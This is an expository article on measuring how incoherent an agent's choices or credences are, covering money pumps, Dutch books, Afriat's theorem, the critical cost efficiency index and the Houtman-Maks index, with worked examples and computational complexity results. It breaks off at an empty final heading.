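# Measuring how incoherent an agent is by how much can be extracted from it

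## Incoherent choices, incoherent credences and the sure losses they permit

An agent is anything that chooses among goods or puts prices on bets, such as a shopper, a household or a statistician. It is incoherent when its choices, or its degrees of belief, contradict one another. Someone who knows the agent's habits can then propose a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that together are certain to leave it poorer. Economists call such a trader an arbitrageur.

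A measure of incoherence puts a number on the contradiction. Several measures use the size of the sure loss, on the assumption that the more an arbitrageur can take from an agent, the more incoherent the agent is. Others count the choices that are inconsistent with the rest, or calculate how far the agent is from being coherent. Economists have applied such measures to purchase records, and statisticians and philosophers have applied them to the odds at which a person would bet.

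### Choices that contradict one another

The economists' evidence is a data set, which is a finite list of observations that each pair a set of prices with the bundle of goods the agent bought at those prices. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) begins with a data set of two goods and two observations. At prices (1, 2), meaning that good 1 costs 1 per unit and good 2 costs 2, the agent buys the bundle (1, 2), which is one unit of good 1 and two of good 2. At prices (2, 1) it buys the bundle (2, 1). Each purchase costs 1×1 + 2×2 = 5, while the other bundle would have cost 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 at the same prices.

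Economists infer preferences from such facts. If an agent buys bundle x when bundle y costs no more, then x is revealed preferred to y, written x R y. If y costs strictly less, then x is strictly revealed preferred to y, written x P y. The preference is strict because an agent that likes having more could have bought y and spent the remaining money on a little extra of everything, so it must value x above y. In the example, (1, 2) and (2, 1) are each strictly revealed preferred to the other, which no single ranking of bundles allows.

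An arbitrageur with a small stock of goods can make money from this. At prices (1, 2), the arbitrageur sells the agent (1, 2) for 5 and buys (2, 1) for 4, which nets 1. At prices (2, 1), the arbitrageur sells the agent (2, 1) for 5 and buys (1, 2) for 4, which nets another 1. The arbitrageur's stock is back where it started and the profit is 2. This is a money pump, meaning a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave everybody's goods unchanged and the agent with less money.

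The agent lost 2 even though it received the bundles it wanted at the going prices. Lanier and colleagues point out that it could have had the same two bundles for less by swapping the dates, buying (2, 1) on the day it cost 4 and then (1, 2) on the day that bundle cost 4. It would have spent 8 instead of 10, so the loss exists even without an arbitrageur. Echenique, Lee and Shum, who built an index on trades of this sort in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, describe their own arbitrageur as "a fictional character".

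The weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP, forbids a contradiction between two observations: if x R y, then not y P x. WARP is not enough to recover a utility function behind the agent's choices, although Paul Samuelson, who introduced it, thought it would be (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003, *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*). A case with three goods shows why. Suppose an agent buys an apple for 2 when a pear costs 1 and a fig costs 3. Later it buys a pear for 2 when a fig costs 1 and an apple costs 3. Then it buys a fig for 2 when an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 3. Any two of these purchases are compatible, so WARP holds, but all three together rank apple above pear, pear above fig and fig above apple.

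The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids cycles of every length. A data set satisfies GARP if it contains no chain of bundles x₁ R x₂ R … R xₙ in which xₙ P x₁. Sydney Afriat called this condition cyclical consistency, and Hal Varian named it GARP. A preference is transitive if it puts x above z whenever it puts x above y and y above z. According to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), choices that satisfy WARP but violate GARP can come from an agent that has a definite preference between any two bundles, but not from one whose preference is also transitive. Choices that violate WARP cannot come from either kind of agent.

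### Afriat's theorem

GARP matters so much because of a theorem in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (Afriat, 1964), a discussion paper that was published in 1967. A utility function assigns a number to every bundle. It explains a data set if, in each observation, the bundle the agent bought has at least as high a number as every other bundle that cost no more. Afriat's theorem is that a data set satisfies GARP exactly when it can be explained by a utility function that is continuous, concave (roughly, further units of a good add no more than earlier ones did) and strictly increasing in the quantities of goods.

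*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) notes that without the requirement that utility increase, every data set would pass, because a constant utility function makes the agent indifferent among all bundles and so explains any purchases.

One half of the theorem is easy. If an increasing utility function U explains the data, then each step x R y means that U(x) is at least U(y), and each step x P y means that U(x) is greater. Follow a forbidden cycle round to its start and U(x₁) comes out greater than itself. The other half is the surprising one. Afriat showed that when GARP holds there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each per observation, such that for every pair of observations s and t

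uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ),

where pₜ·x is the cost of bundle x at the prices of observation t. The number uₜ serves as the utility of the bundle bought in observation t, and λₜ as the worth to the agent of one more unit of money at that time. Given such numbers, the function U(x) = minₜ {uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)} explains the data.

In each purchase in the running example, the bundle the agent didn't buy cost 1 less than the one it bought, so the inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ are both positive, so no well-behaved utility function explains the two purchases.

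Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, turned this into a practical test that assumes no particular formula for utility. According to Fostel and colleagues, the number of steps the test takes grows with the cube of the number of observations, although the number of possible cycles grows exponentially. They also warn against reading much into the utility function it produces. If every bundle was too expensive on the days when the agent bought something else, the data reveal no preferences, GARP holds trivially, and the constructed function can rank the bundles in any order.

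Every violation of GARP is a money pump in which the arbitrageur does not lose money in any round of trading. An arbitrageur who will take a loss in one round to gain more in another can sometimes profit even from an agent whose choices satisfy GARP.

### Credences that contradict one another

A credence is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* adopts the usual assumption that an agent's credence in a proposition is the price it thinks fair for a bet that pays 1 if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. An agent with credence 0.5 in heads values such a bet on heads at 0.5, and will buy or sell it at that price. Skyrms's *Coherence* explains that the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti went further in 1937 and identified personal probability with this value.

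Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.4 that it will not. The arbitrageur sells it both bets for 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. Exactly one bet will win and pay 1, so the agent loses 0.1 whether or not it rains. If its credences had been 0.3 and 0.4, the arbitrageur would have bought both bets for 0.7 and collected 1, and the agent would have lost 0.3. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the agent would accept individually but that together guarantee it a loss. As with the two bundles, neither credence is wrong by itself, since a credence of 0.7 in rain is coherent with one of 0.3 in no rain.

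De Finetti's criterion of coherence covers any number of bets and payoffs other than 0 and 1. A prevision is the price that an agent treats as fair for a gamble with any payoffs, so a credence is the prevision of a bet on an event. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, state the criterion as follows. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be quantities whose values depend on which state s of the world obtains, and let c₁, …, cₙ be the agent's previsions for them. For small enough stakes aᵢ, positive when the agent buys and negative when it sells, the agent regards aᵢ(Xᵢ − cᵢ) as a fair gamble. Its previsions are incoherent if and only if some choice of stakes makes

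supₛ Σᵢ aᵢ(Xᵢ(s) − cᵢ) < 0.

The left-hand side is the agent's best result in any state (strictly, the least upper bound of its results over all states). If it is below zero, the agent loses in every state. For the rain bets with both stakes at 1, the sum is 1 − 0.7 − 0.4 = −0.1 in both states. *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018) presents the same condition as a game in which the agent first names its prices and has no further move. The opponent then picks a finite set of quantities and a stake for each.

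For credences, two theorems play the role that Afriat's theorem plays for choices. The first is that if an agent's betting prices violate the laws of probability, there is a Dutch book against it. The second, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955, is that there is no Dutch book if the prices obey those laws. Hájek complains that writers often neglect the second theorem, and he is right to insist on it. If agents with probabilistic credences were also open to sure losses, being open to them would not count against anyone.

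The argument also assumes that an agent that finds each bet fair must find the whole package fair. In Hájek's counterexample, someone who needs a bus ticket may care little for either of two small prizes alone, since neither would cover the fare, but care a good deal for the two together, which would. De Finetti's restriction to small stakes partly avoids this problem, because most agents value small enough amounts of money roughly in proportion to their size, but it does not help with someone who is only a few pence short of the fare.

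### Why a yes-or-no verdict is not enough

GARP and de Finetti's criterion each sort agents into two classes, which is too crude for many purposes. In the lecture notes *Testing for Rationality*, Dean (2015) says that real data almost always violate GARP and that a single mistake is enough to fail an entire data set. An agent that makes a hundred purchases, ninety-nine of them consistent with one another, can fail the test just as an agent that picks bundles at random would.

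Small contradictions also count the same as large ones. In a variant of the running example, the agent buys (1.6, 1.7) at prices (1, 2) and (1.7, 1.6) at prices (2, 1). It still spends 5 each time, but the other bundle would have cost 4.9. This agent violates WARP and GARP, as the original does, but the arbitrageur earns only 0.2 from the same pair of trades, down from 2. Similarly, credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.31 in no rain are incoherent, as are credences of 0.95 in each, though the first pair might be a rounding error and the second suggests a serious mistake.

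Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, called tests of this kind "sharp" and thought few economists were interested in what they test. Nobody seriously expects consumers to maximize utility exactly. For most purposes it matters whether they come close, and failing the test doesn't show whether they do. The case for measuring degrees of incoherence is at least as strong for credences, since full coherence, on Hájek's account, is an ideal for agents that know every logical truth, which humans do not.

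So what number should say how bad a failure is, and should it be the loss? Researchers have tried three broad approaches.

Some indices count faults. The Houtman-Maks index is the size of the largest subset of observations that satisfies GARP, which is one out of two in the running example. Other indices measure the faults in money. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index is the largest share of every budget that can be kept while the choices satisfy GARP, which is 0.8 in the example. The money pump index is the arbitrageur's takings as a share of what the agent spent, which is 0.2. A third sort measures a distance, such as that from the agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* compares proposals of all three sorts for credences, and *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) describes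 distance and sure loss as the long-established pair. Dean regards the indices for choice data as "somewhat arbitrary", and the spread of values for the same two purchases (a half, 0.8 and 0.2) suggests why one might think so.

Monetary loss is easy to understand, but its raw size is not an adequate measure of incoherence because an arbitrageur can often make it as large as he likes. Schervish and colleagues note that if the arbitrageur doubles every stake, the agent loses twice as much, although its previsions have not changed. Repeating trades can also increase the loss. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will apparently pay a small fee for each swap to a good it prefers, return to the good it started with, and be willing to repeat the cycle, so its total loss depends on how long the arbitrageur continues.

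A data set is less open to this problem because it fixes the quantities and the number of purchases. But an agent that bought ten times as much of everything would still lose 20 instead of 2, with no change in the pattern of its choices. To measure incoherence, the loss has to be divided by something, such as the size of the bets or the amount the agent spent, and the choice of divisor can change which of two agents counts as more incoherent.

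## The view that incoherence is inefficient spending (Afriat's index)

GARP gives small contradictions the same weight as large ones. Afriat proposed, for firms in 1972 and for consumers in 1973, ignoring small differences in cost and measuring how large a difference one must ignore before the contradictions disappear. The resulting critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) has become the standard measure of incoherent choice. In *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2022) counted at least 70 empirical papers that use the index and argued that most of them misdescribe what it means.

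### The definition

Choose a number e between 0 and 1. The bundle xₜ, bought at prices pₜ, is revealed preferred to xₛ at level e, written xₜ R(e) xₛ, if

e pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ,

and strictly so if the left side is greater. At e = 1 this is the ordinary relation. At e = 0.9, a bundle counts as rejected only if it cost at most 90 per cent of what the agent spent. Varian calls 1 − e a "margin of error" that the analyst grants the agent. As e falls, comparisons drop out of the relation, until at e = 0 none is left and GARP holds trivially. The CCEI is the supremum, or least upper bound, of the values of e at which the relaxed relation satisfies GARP.

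In the running example, the agent spends 5 each time, and the other bundle would have cost 4. Each bundle is revealed preferred to the other as long as 5e ≥ 4. When e is above 0.8, both comparisons are strict and GARP fails. At 0.8 both are ties, which GARP allows, and below 0.8 there are no comparisons, so the CCEI is 0.8. The milder variant, in which the other bundle would have cost 4.9, scores 0.98. The agent that cycled through apples, pears and figs scores 0.5, because each time it passed over a fruit that cost half as much as the one it bought. Buying ten times as much of everything changes none of these scores, since the index compares costs only within a single observation.

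More generally, call pₜ·xₛ / pₜ·xₜ the cost ratio of the step from xₜ to xₛ. A cycle breaks once e falls below the largest cost ratio in it, so for data that violate GARP

CCEI = min over cycles (max over steps in the cycle of the cost ratio).

The definition needs a supremum because there may be no largest e at which GARP holds. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, give a case with two observations and cost ratios of 0.5 and 0.6. GARP holds for every e below 0.6 but fails at 0.6, where one comparison is a tie and the other is still strict. The CCEI is the supremum, 0.6.

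### How to compute it

The calculation tests GARP repeatedly at different values of e.

1. Fix e, starting with 1.
2. For every pair of observations t and s, compare e pₜ·xₜ with pₜ·xₛ. Record whether xₜ R(e) xₛ, and whether the comparison is strict.
3. Take the transitive closure of the relation, which means adding a link from t to s wherever a chain of links leads from t to s. Warshall's algorithm does this by taking each observation m in turn as a stepping stone: if t leads to m and m leads to s, it records that t leads to s.
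4. Look for a strict cycle, that is, a pair in which t leads to s while xₛ is strictly revealed preferred to xₜ at level e. If there is one, GARP fails at this e.
5. If GARP failed, try a lower e. If it held, try a higher one. Each time, pick the midpoint of the interval in which the answer must lie.

The last step works because lowering e can only remove comparisons, so if GARP holds at one value of e, it holds at every smaller value. In the running example, GARP fails at 1, holds at 1/2 and 3/4, fails at 7/8 and 13/16, and holds at 25/32. These six tests place the index between 0.781 and 0.813, and ten more would narrow that range to a width of about 0.00003.

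Like the ordinary test of GARP, the procedure doesn't need to list the cycles, so it is quick for the few dozen choices of a typical experiment. Cherchye and colleagues also showed how to get the exact value. The test's result can change only when e passes one of the cost ratios, so it is enough to sort those ratios and search them by halving the list each time. Twenty-five observations have at most 600 such ratios, so the search needs about ten tests.

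### What the number means

The index is popular because it is quick to compute, but that doesn't explain why its value matters. The best explanation is in Polisson and Quah (2024), *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. They begin by describing a coherent shopper in two ways, as one that gets the most utility its money will buy or as one that pays as little as possible for the utility it gets. A utility function U *cost-rationalizes* a data set if, in each observation, every bundle at least as good as the purchased one would have cost at least as much.

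The relaxed version of cost-rationalization lets the agent overspend a little. A utility function U cost-rationalizes the data at level e if every bundle x with U(x) ≥ U(xₜ) costs at least e pₜ·xₜ at prices pₜ. If e is 0.9, the agent could never have reached the utility it got for less than 90 per cent of what it paid. Polisson and Quah prove that a continuous, strictly increasing U with this property exists if and only if the data satisfy GARP at level e.

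Part of the proof shows that the two descriptions of the agent stay equivalent when both are relaxed. Suppose first that the purchased bundle is at least as good as everything that costs no more than a share e of what the agent spent. If a bundle as good as the purchase cost less than that share, the agent could add a little to it, stay within the limit and have something better than what it bought, which contradicts the first supposition. Now suppose instead that no bundle as good as the purchase costs less than the share e. If a strictly better bundle cost exactly that share, the agent could trim it slightly and still have something better than the purchase for less, which contradicts the second supposition.

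The other part of the proof constructs the utility function by the same method as Afriat's theorem, with each budget scaled down by e. For the running example at e = 0.8 one such function is

U(a, b) = min {a + 2b, 2a + b},

where a and b are the quantities of goods 1 and 2. Both purchased bundles have a utility of 4. At prices (1, 2), a utility of 4 costs at least 4, and the bundle (2, 1) provides it at that price. The agent paid 5, so it overspent by 20 per cent, and by symmetry it did the same in the other observation.

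With a different utility function the answer is different. If the agent's utility were 2a + b, its second purchase would be faultless. But it could have had the utility of its first purchase from two units of good 1 alone, at a cost of 2 instead of 5, so it overspent there by 60 per cent. The CCEI uses the utility function that puts the agent in the best light, in the sense of making its worst purchase as efficient as possible. In symbols,

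Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures incoherence as inefficient spending. For a given utility function U, calculate the share of spending at each observation t that the agent could have saved while still reaching U(xₜ), the utility of the bundle it bought. Then take the largest of these shares. 1 − CCEI is the infimum of this largest share over all utility functions U.

Polisson and Quah also explain why cost should matter to an agent whose budget looks fixed. A researcher usually sees only part of what a household buys, such as its groceries. Even if the household's total income is fixed, it can use any money it saves on groceries to buy other things, so overspending on groceries is a mistake by the household's own standards.

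A second justification comes from psychology. *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index* (Dziewulski, 2018) considers an agent that has consistent preferences but cannot tell similar bundles apart. The idea comes from the Weber-Fechner law, which says that people notice a difference between two stimuli, such as two weights, only if the ratio between them is large enough. The agent has a noticeable difference λ > 1 if it always sees that a bundle scaled up by λ or more is better than the original. It never chooses a bundle when it can afford one that it can see is better, but it may choose wrongly among bundles that look alike.

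Suppose the agent in the running example has λ = 1.2. At prices (1, 2) it could have afforded (2.4, 1.2), which is 1.2 times the bundle (2, 1) and costs 4.8. The agent can see that this larger bundle is better than (2, 1). But it bought (1, 2), so (1, 2) cannot be noticeably worse than the larger bundle and must truly be better than (2, 1). By the same reasoning, the other observation shows that (2, 1) is better than (1, 2), so λ = 1.2 does not remove the contradiction. Once λ exceeds 1.25, the scaled-up bundle costs more than the agent's budget of 5, and the argument no longer applies. Dziewulski proved that the smallest noticeable difference that can explain a data set (strictly, the infimum) is always 1 divided by the CCEI. Here the CCEI is 0.8, so the smallest noticeable difference is 1/0.8 = 1.25.

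The theorem shows that poor discrimination could have produced the choices, but not that it did, because any other cause of the same choices would give the same number. Some of the numbers are also hard to accept as facts about perception. When Dziewulski applied the model to an experiment with 1,182 Dutch adults, the median subject needed a just-noticeable difference of 1.075, which is plausible, but a tenth needed 1.48 or more, which would mean they couldn't tell that one bundle was larger than another by nearly half.

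### A separate allowance for each purchase

Afriat's index shrinks every budget by the same proportion, even if only one purchase causes the violation. The main criticism of the index in Varian's *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (1990) is that a single number gives little information about which observations are responsible. Varian's alternative, also based on a construction of Afriat's, gives each observation its own eₜ and finds the values closest to 1 that satisfy GARP, for instance by minimizing Σₜ (1 − eₜ)².

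In the running example, we can lower one of the two numbers to just under 0.8 and leave the other at 1, because a cycle of two steps disappears when either step does. The sum of squares is then about 0.04, half what it would be with both numbers at 0.8. The difference grows with the size of the data set. If an agent makes a hundred purchases and the only contradiction is between two of them, with cost ratios of 0.8, its CCEI is 0.8, the same as for the agent that made only two purchases, but the average of Varian's numbers is 0.998.

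Varian applied the idea to 38 long-term patients at Central Islip State Hospital in New York, who earned tokens and spent them on goods such as cigarettes, candy and milk. Over seven weeks the experimenters doubled some prices and halved others. Nine patients violated GARP, but only 14 weekly choices needed an eₜ below 1, and only five of those needed one below 0.95. The lowest CCEI for any patient was 0.81. Varian's numbers for that patient are 0.81 in the fifth week, 0.99 in the sixth and 1 in the other five, so the single score makes the patient's choices look much worse than the weekly numbers do.

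The best eₜ are hard to compute. Varian approximated the solution to the minimization problem by repeatedly breaking each cycle at the observation that needs the smallest adjustment. He said in his other article on the subject that solving the problem exactly was much more demanding. Cherchye and colleagues later proved that the exact problem is NP-hard by turning a known hard problem into a shopping problem. Given any network, they create one good and one observation for each node. In each node's observation, its own good costs 1 and the agent buys one unit of it, the goods of linked nodes cost almost nothing, and all other goods cost 2. Observations of linked nodes then contradict each other severely, and observations of unlinked nodes do not conflict. Satisfying GARP requires shrinking budgets almost to nothing, except at a set of nodes with no links between them. Finding the best eₜ therefore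 amounts to finding the largest such set, for which no fast general method is known.

The result holds whether one minimizes the sum of the shortfalls 1 − eₜ, the sum of their squares, or the sum of any other fixed power. As the power grows without limit, the problem becomes Afriat's, in which only the largest shortfall matters. This makes Afriat's index quick to compute but also coarse.

### Whether a score of 0.8 means that 20 per cent of income is wasted

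Most papers that use the index say that an agent with a CCEI of 0.8 wastes 20 per cent of its income. Varian wrote that the index allows the agent to "waste" a fraction of its income at each observation, and *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (2021) refers to wealth "left on the table". Many readers find this the most attractive feature of the index, because it expresses an abstract inconsistency in terms of money.

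Echenique objects that waste makes sense only if there is something the agent could have had for less. That something can't be utility in the ordinary sense, because no utility function is compatible with the agent's choices. It might be the bundles themselves, which he tests with an example. At prices (1/2, 1) an agent buys (0.4, 0.8), and at prices (1, 1/2) it buys (1, 0), spending 1 each time. The second bundle would have cost 0.5 at the first prices, and the first bundle would have cost 0.8 at the second prices. The cycle disappears when e falls below 0.8, the larger of these costs as a fraction of spending, so the CCEI is 0.8.

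If the agent had bought both bundles at the second set of prices, it would have spent 1.8 instead of 2 on the same goods. Echenique notes that this saving of 0.2 seems to fit the usual interpretation, although it is a fifth of one budget and only a tenth of the agent's total spending. But the agent could also have swapped the two purchases, buying (1, 0) at the first prices for 0.5 and (0.4, 0.8) at the second for 0.8. It would then have spent 1.3, a saving of 35 per cent. In the running example the same swap saves exactly 20 per cent, but only because that example's two cost ratios happen to be equal.

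Polisson and Quah have a good reply to part of this. Consider an agent that buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2). It spends 2 and then 8, but exchanging the purchases would have cost 4 each time, so it too could have saved 20 per cent. Yet its choices satisfy GARP and its CCEI is 1. Perhaps the second observation fell in a festive season, when food was expensive and the household wanted more of it anyway. A coherent agent may choose when to eat well, and the saving from exchanging purchases ignores that choice. That saving is therefore a poor measure of waste, and the CCEI's departure from it is not a flaw.

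This defends the index, but not the reading of it as a measure of the share of total income wasted. If an agent has a CCEI of 0.8, there is a well-behaved utility function under which it never overspent by materially more than 20 per cent on any purchase. Under every such function, it overspent by 20 per cent, or very nearly, on at least one purchase. Both statements concern individual purchases, not income as a whole. In Echenique's example, one utility function makes the first purchase fully efficient and puts all the overspending, about 0.2, in the second, so the agent may have wasted only a tenth of its money. For the agent with one contradiction in a hundred purchases of equal cost, the figure could be as low as 0.2 per cent.

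Polisson and Quah disagree with Echenique less than it seems. They see no difficulty in interpreting the index, while he calls it hard to interpret, but he recommends that applied papers adopt their exact wording. Dziewulski seems to have moved toward Echenique's view. In his 2018 draft he credited the index with an "appealing economic interpretation" as a share of wealth wasted, but in the abstract of his 2020 journal version he wrote of its "lack of an appealing economic interpretation".

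### Where to draw the line

It is unclear how low a score must be to call an agent incoherent. Varian suggested the "magic number" of significance tests, 5 per cent, and in the hospital study he adopted a cut-off of 0.95 "perhaps for sentimental reasons". In a significance test, 5 per cent is the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis, which has no connection with inefficient spending of 5 per cent of a budget.

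No fixed threshold could suit every data set, because the score depends on the budgets as well as on the agent. Echenique imagines an agent that alternates between two preferences, spending 98 per cent of its budget on good 2 under one and 98 per cent on good 3 under the other. If it faces prices (1, 1, 0.1) and then (1, 0.1, 1), its CCEI is about 0.2. If the second prices are (0.1, 1, 1) instead, there is no violation and it scores 1, though its preferences are just as unstable. Experimenters often check their budgets by calculating how an agent that chooses at random would score, but that wouldn't reveal the problem here, because the two pairs of prices differ only in the labels of the goods and random choice does equally well on both.

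One response is to replace the monetary threshold with a statistical one. Echenique mentions a test by Cherchye, Demuynck, De Rock and Lanier that takes random behaviour as the null hypothesis and uses the CCEI to decide whether to reject it. This gives the cut-off a clear meaning, but an agent can be more coherent than a random chooser and still be seriously incoherent. Varian originally wanted an index because statistical significance does not show whether a violation matters economically.

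Choices can also violate the axioms and still score exactly 1, as Murphy and Banerjee (2014) point out in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*. This happens when one comparison in the cycle is a tie. Suppose an agent buys (1, 3) at prices (1, 1), when (3, 1) would also have cost 4. Later, at prices (2, 1), it buys (3, 1) for 7 when (1, 3) would have cost 5. The first purchase reveals that (1, 3) is at least as good as (3, 1), and the second that (3, 1) is strictly better. GARP fails, but lowering e even slightly below 1 removes the tied comparison and breaks the cycle, so the score, which is a supremum over e, is still 1.

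Murphy and Banerjee found that such cases made up most of the violations in three of the four studies they reviewed, and they recommend designing experiments so that ties are rare. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) calls an index accurate if a data set gets a perfect score exactly when a well-behaved utility function can explain it. Many standard indices fail this test, although the paper argues they are "essentially accurate" in a weaker sense.

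The perfect score is defensible on Polisson and Quah's reading. Suppose that the agent likes (3, 1) very slightly more than (1, 3). Then its second purchase may be exactly right, and its first was only slightly worse than the other bundle it could have bought for the same money. But an arbitrageur could still profit from this agent. He could exchange the bundles with it at no profit at the first prices, then at the second prices sell it (3, 1) for 7 and buy (1, 3) from it for 5, keeping 2 of the 11 that it spent.

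## The view that incoherence is how many choices must be discarded or changed (Houtman and Maks)

Afriat's index gives the same score to an agent that made a hundred purchases, only two of which contradict each other, and to an agent that made just those two. In 1985 Houtman and Maks proposed a measure that distinguishes them, based on how many observations one has to discard before the rest are consistent.

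### The definition

The Houtman-Maks index is the size of the largest subset of observations that satisfies GARP. Many economists divide it by the total number of observations, so that a fully consistent agent scores 1. Varian's scheme gives each purchase its own eₜ, and Cherchye and colleagues point out that restricting each eₜ to 0 or 1 gives the Houtman-Maks index. Setting eₜ to 1 leaves an observation unchanged, while setting it to 0 means the observation no longer reveals any preference.

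The running example scores 1 out of 2, while an agent with one such pair among a hundred purchases scores 99 out of 100.

Suppose an agent chooses an apple over a pear, a pear over a fig and a fig over an apple. The three choices form a cycle, but the first two fit the ranking apple, pear, fig, so the index is 2 out of 3. Dropping either of the other choices instead would also break the cycle. The index shows how many choices must be dropped, but it may not show which ones were mistakes. Heufer and Hjertstrand (2014), in *Consistent Subsets*, see an advantage in being able to restrict further analysis to the largest consistent subset. But when several subsets tie for largest, the analyst has to pick one, and in this example each gives a different ranking of the fruits.

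### The case for counting

Afriat's and Varian's indices can't score the fruit example because they depend on what the rejected options would have cost, and the example contains no prices. In *How Consistent are your Choice Data?*, Dean and Martin (2009) consider the main attraction of the Houtman-Maks index to be that it applies to any data that reveal a preference between options, including choices between jobs or medical treatments.

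The index is also robust, in that one mistaken choice requires discarding at most one observation. Other ways of counting faults lack this property. One of them, which Dean attributes to Famulari, counts the pairs of options for which the choices directly reveal one preference and indirectly reveal the opposite. Suppose an agent chooses a from {a, b, c, d}, b from {b, c, d} and c from {c, d}, which fits the ranking a, b, c, d. Then, offered all four again, it chooses d. Now d and each other option are revealed preferred to one another, so every pair of options is part of some cycle. The agent therefore gets the worst possible score on Famulari's measure. The Houtman-Maks index is 3 out of 4, because discarding the last choice makes the rest consistent. If the agent then chose c from all four options, Famulari's measure could not get worse, but the Houtman-Maks index would fall to 3 out of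 5.

However, a high score is not always impressive, because random choices can also score high. *Consistent subsets* (Demetry and Hjertstrand, 2023) gives an example with 20 purchases of two goods, of which 15 are consistent with one another. Simulated shoppers who choose at random from the same budgets have a median score of 16.

The same article reports scores for an experiment by Choi, Fisman, Gale and Kariv. Each of its 93 subjects made 50 decisions about how to split a budget between two assets, only one of which would pay out. Seventy-seven subjects scored 45 or more out of 50, 14 scored between 40 and 44, and two scored below 40. Demetry and Hjertstrand also simulated 1,000 sets of random choices for each subject. Six subjects scored no higher than the best of their simulated sets, so their scores alone give little reason to think they had consistent preferences.

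### Why the index is hard to compute

The obvious method is to try removing each choice, then each pair, then each group of three, and so on, until the remaining choices are consistent. Dean and Martin considered a subject who made 50 choices, of which at most 41 are consistent with each other. They calculated that this method would have to rule out every subset of 42 or more choices, over 655 million in total, before finding the answer.

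The observations can be drawn as a graph, with a node for each observation and an arrow from t to s if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ. A violation of GARP is a closed loop of arrows in which at least one preference is strict. Discarding an observation removes its node and every arrow attached to it. If there are no ties, the task is therefore to remove the fewest nodes that will leave no loops. This is the feedback vertex set problem, which is NP-hard. Houtman and Maks noticed the connection to that problem themselves.

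A proof that computing the index is NP-hard must show that purchase data can reproduce every case of some known hard problem, because the graphs that arise from purchase data might otherwise all be easy to solve. Cherchye and colleagues proved this by reusing their construction for Varian's index, in which the hard problem is to find a graph's largest *independent set*, the largest set of nodes with no links between them.

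Take a network of three nodes in which node 2 has links to nodes 1 and 3, but nodes 1 and 3 have no link to each other. Let ε be a very small price. The construction gives three observations:

- At prices (1, ε, 2), the agent buys one unit of good 1.
- At prices (ε, 1, ε), it buys one unit of good 2.
- At prices (2, ε, 1), it buys one unit of good 3.

When the agent bought good 1, good 2 was almost free, and when it bought good 2, good 1 was almost free. These two purchases contradict each other, as do the purchases of goods 2 and 3. But good 3 was too expensive when the agent bought good 1, and good 1 was too expensive when it bought good 3, so neither purchase shows a preference between the two goods. The largest consistent subset is the purchases of goods 1 and 3, which corresponds to the largest independent set, nodes 1 and 3.

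For any network, the Houtman-Maks index equals the size of the largest independent set, so computing the index is at least as hard as finding that set.

The proof also rules out good approximations by fast algorithms. Because the two sizes are equal, any approximation to the index would give an equally good approximation to the size of the largest independent set, which is hard even to approximate. In the published version of their article, Cherchye and colleagues state that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of order n^(1−δ) of the true index for any δ > 0, where n is the number of observations. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.) Keeping just one purchase always satisfies GARP and is wrong by a factor of at most n, so no fast algorithm can guarantee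 to do much better than this trivial method.

The four authors obtained results for three indices and four axioms. The table follows the version in *Testing Theories of Choice Behaviour* (Smeulders 2015), a doctoral thesis by one of the four. The entries for Afriat's index show how the number of steps grows with n.

| Axiom | What it rules out or requires | Afriat's index | Varian's index | Houtman-Maks index |
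|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARP | No two different bundles are revealed preferred to each other | n² | NP-hard, no constant-factor approximation | NP-hard, no constant-factor approximation |
| SARP (strong axiom) | No cycle of different bundles, even if every step is a tie | n² log n | NP-hard, no constant-factor approximation | NP-hard, no constant-factor approximation |
| GARP | No cycle that contains a strict preference | n² log n | NP-hard, no constant-factor approximation | NP-hard, no constant-factor approximation |
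| HARP (homothetic axiom) | Choices fit a utility function for which a larger budget changes the amounts bought but not their proportions | n³ | NP-hard, no constant-factor approximation | NP-hard, no constant-factor approximation |

The table's version of WARP is slightly stricter than the one defined earlier because it also forbids ties between two different bundles. The GARP entry relies on the same thesis's method for testing the axiom, which takes about n² steps, compared with n³ for the older test.

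The columns for Varian's index and the Houtman-Maks index are the same for every axiom because the same construction works for all of them. Every contradiction it produces is between two purchases and is severe enough to violate even the weakest axiom.

Outside consumer theory, too, testing for consistency can be easier than counting the exceptions. He and Hu (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability*, studied surveys in which people answer the same questions several times under different constraints. Their test determines whether one set of ideal answers and a well-behaved utility function could explain all the responses. They proved that, with n rounds of m questions, the test needs to check at most 2(m + 1)n of the 2ⁿ apparent cases, plus n cases in which the ideal is one of the answers given. This makes the test fast, but they also proved that finding the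 largest consistent set of rounds is NP-hard.

### Why researchers can usually compute it anyway

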